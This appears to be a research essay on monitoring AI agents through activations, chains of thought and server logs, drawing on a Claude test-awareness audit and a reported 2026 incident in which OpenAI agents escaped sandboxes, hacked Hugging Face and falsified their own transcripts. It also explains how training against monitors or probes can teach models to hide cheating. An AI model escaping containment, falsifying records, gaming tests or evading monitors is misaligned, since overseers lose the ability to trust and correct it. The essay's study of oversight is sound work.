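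The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it helps tools that read internals.

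Activations can also show that a good test result depends on the model recognizing the test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers steered its activations away from directions associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios in most settings, and in 8% to 9% at most. Steering in random directions had no such effect. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the highest rate was no worse than its predecessor's.

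### What investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and original chains of thought.

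They could not query the internal research model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This ruled out any check that requires running it again, such as rewording a question, steering the model or computing its activations.

Henry says he found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's. He counts 51 pages in OpenAI's report, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 37, so he may have searched a different version. OpenAI says its review covered chains of thought, actions and final outputs. The investigation therefore seems to have relied entirely on what the agents wrote and did, though someone may have examined activations without the reports mentioning it.

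METR needed both the board and the transcripts to find out how complete the transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran a different command from the one recorded. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but its automated search missed some.

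Test results supported part of the agents' account. METR found that the agents who looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the cheating, and it doesn't depend on the agents' written reasoning.

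Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. METR reports that these agents made errors it didn't notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so using a different model for part of the analysis would have helped check for shared blind spots.

OpenAI also had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and decided they did not need to stop it. According to a passage Henry quotes from OpenAI's report, the chain-of-thought monitor the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also tested a system that reviews agents' actions and found that it would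 have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI made both claims with hindsight, and the alerts would have helped only if staff had recognized their importance, which they failed to do in June.

### Why some views should stay out of training

If developers train a model to avoid triggering a monitor, the monitor can become less informative. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of its tasks and admits it in its chain of thought in 90% of those cases. A monitor that catches every admission, with no false alarms, flags 9% of all tasks. The developer then penalizes the agent for every flag, and the flag rate falls to 0.5%.

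| | Tasks with cheating | Cheating that the agent admits | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| After training, if the agent learned not to cheat | 0.56% | 90% | 0.5% |
| After training, if it learned not to admit it | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The monitor shows the same improvement in both cases because the penalty depends only on what the agent writes. A view not used in training, such as a log of file changes, could distinguish the two cases. If the developer had also penalized the agent for suspicious entries in that log, the agent might have learned to cheat in ways that leave no entry.

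Keeping a view out of training takes care. A developer can hide the chain of thought from the automated graders, so that rewards depend only on the answer and the actions. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning. However, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answers, so a model that learns to be evasive in its answers could become evasive in its reasoning too. Repeated selection can have a similar effect. If a developer tries 20 training methods and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it may have picked the model that hides its cheating best.

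Holding a view back means the developer can't use it in training to correct the problems it reveals. A reasonable compromise is to train on some views and keep at least one for checking. If the held-back view reveals cheating, the developer can look for the faulty task or reward that encouraged it, but penalizing the model for whatever triggered the flag would make that view part of training.

The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this reasoning. The agents tried to falsify the records they thought a scorer would read, but OpenAI found that they were very open about these attempts in their chains of thought and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. They may have been so open because they didn't expect their reasoning to affect their score, but neither OpenAI nor METR ran an experiment that could show this.

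Training can also change activations in ways that defeat a probe. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe ended up detecting none of the cases it was meant to catch. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A deployed model normally has neither, but a developer that trains against its own probe has both, and could accidentally make the probe useless.

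### Cost and outside access

The easiest view to set up is usually a language model that reads text, because it needs only a description of what to look for. A probe takes little compute to run, but someone has to collect labelled examples first. Nobody would have had examples of agents using a secret message board to organize an attack before it happened. An NLA needs no labels for a specific kind of misbehaviour, but it takes a lot of compute to run.

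At about 500 tokens per description, covering every token of a 5-million-token transcript would produce about 2.5 billion tokens of text. Describing 50 activations from each of METR's 1,300 transcripts would take only about 33 million. METR's agents could initially process 40 million tokens a minute, so they could have handled that much text. The problem is choosing which activations to describe, since a random 50 could easily miss a brief plan to falsify a record. It would make more sense to find suspicious passages with a monitor that needs little compute and apply the NLA there.

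Even reading only text was expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits over six days, or around $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, but METR took no payment for the investigation.

Outside auditors can use only the views that a developer gives them. METR praised OpenAI's openness, and OpenAI supplied more data each time the investigators pointed out gaps. But OpenAI also set the scope and limited the public report to 30 original chain-of-thought excerpts, while METR's private report contained more than 100. Readers of the public report have to trust the investigators' paraphrases for the rest.

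The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which this investigation did not cover. OpenAI's review found that cheating and unauthorized probing of its systems increased during training, but the outside investigators had no chance to confirm this.

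An investigator could recompute the activations by feeding a saved transcript through the model on an isolated machine, without letting the model write anything or use any tools. This would be much safer than running the model as an agent again, though the developer would still have to protect the weights. The investigator would also need a complete record of what the model saw, and many of METR's transcripts had small gaps.

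When the original model is unavailable, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations. This could help find passages worth examining, but the activations would show only how the smaller model processes the text. If they indicated deception, that would be evidence that the text looks deceptive to a reader, which a text monitor might have found anyway.

Even with full access, the investigators might not have learned much. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most current techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, all present in this incident. The strongest argument for giving auditors access to activations is that they could test specific claims from the transcripts, such as whether an agent knew that an action was unauthorized. Using activations to search 1,300 transcripts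 for unknown problems is much harder.

### What to do when views conflict

An overseer often has to act before knowing which view is right. Suppose a security tool flags an agent, but a monitor finds nothing wrong in the agent's reasoning. The overseer puts the chance of misbehaviour at 3%, as in the earlier example where only one of two views raised a flag. If a breach would cost $1 million, the expected loss from letting the agent continue is $30,000, so pausing it for an hour to investigate is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. If the agent could only edit a practice document, the same disagreement might not justify interrupting it.

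The overseer should also save the evidence immediately, including the transcript, the server logs and the exact model version. In the Hugging Face case, agents had by 19 July gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but could not rule it out.

Which view deserves more weight depends on the question. A log on a server the agent couldn't modify is better evidence of what the agent did than its own transcript. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the server log shows a different one, the server log is probably correct. The log is little help in explaining why the agent did it, and the chain of thought is a better place to start. An overseer can then check the stated reason against other evidence, as OpenAI's list of unsolved tasks made possible.

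A clear sign of a problem in one view usually deserves more weight than the absence of one in another. In the blackmail test, for example, the NLA missed suspicion that Claude had openly stated, so the absence of a sign there meant little. Absence means more when a view has a good record of detecting the same kind of behaviour. If a probe catches 95% of known cases in similar conversations and stays inactive on this one, a vague remark in the chain of thought becomes less worrying.

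If the conflict remains after these checks, the overseer can block the agent's access to tools that could cause serious harm and let it continue with work that people can easily inspect and undo.
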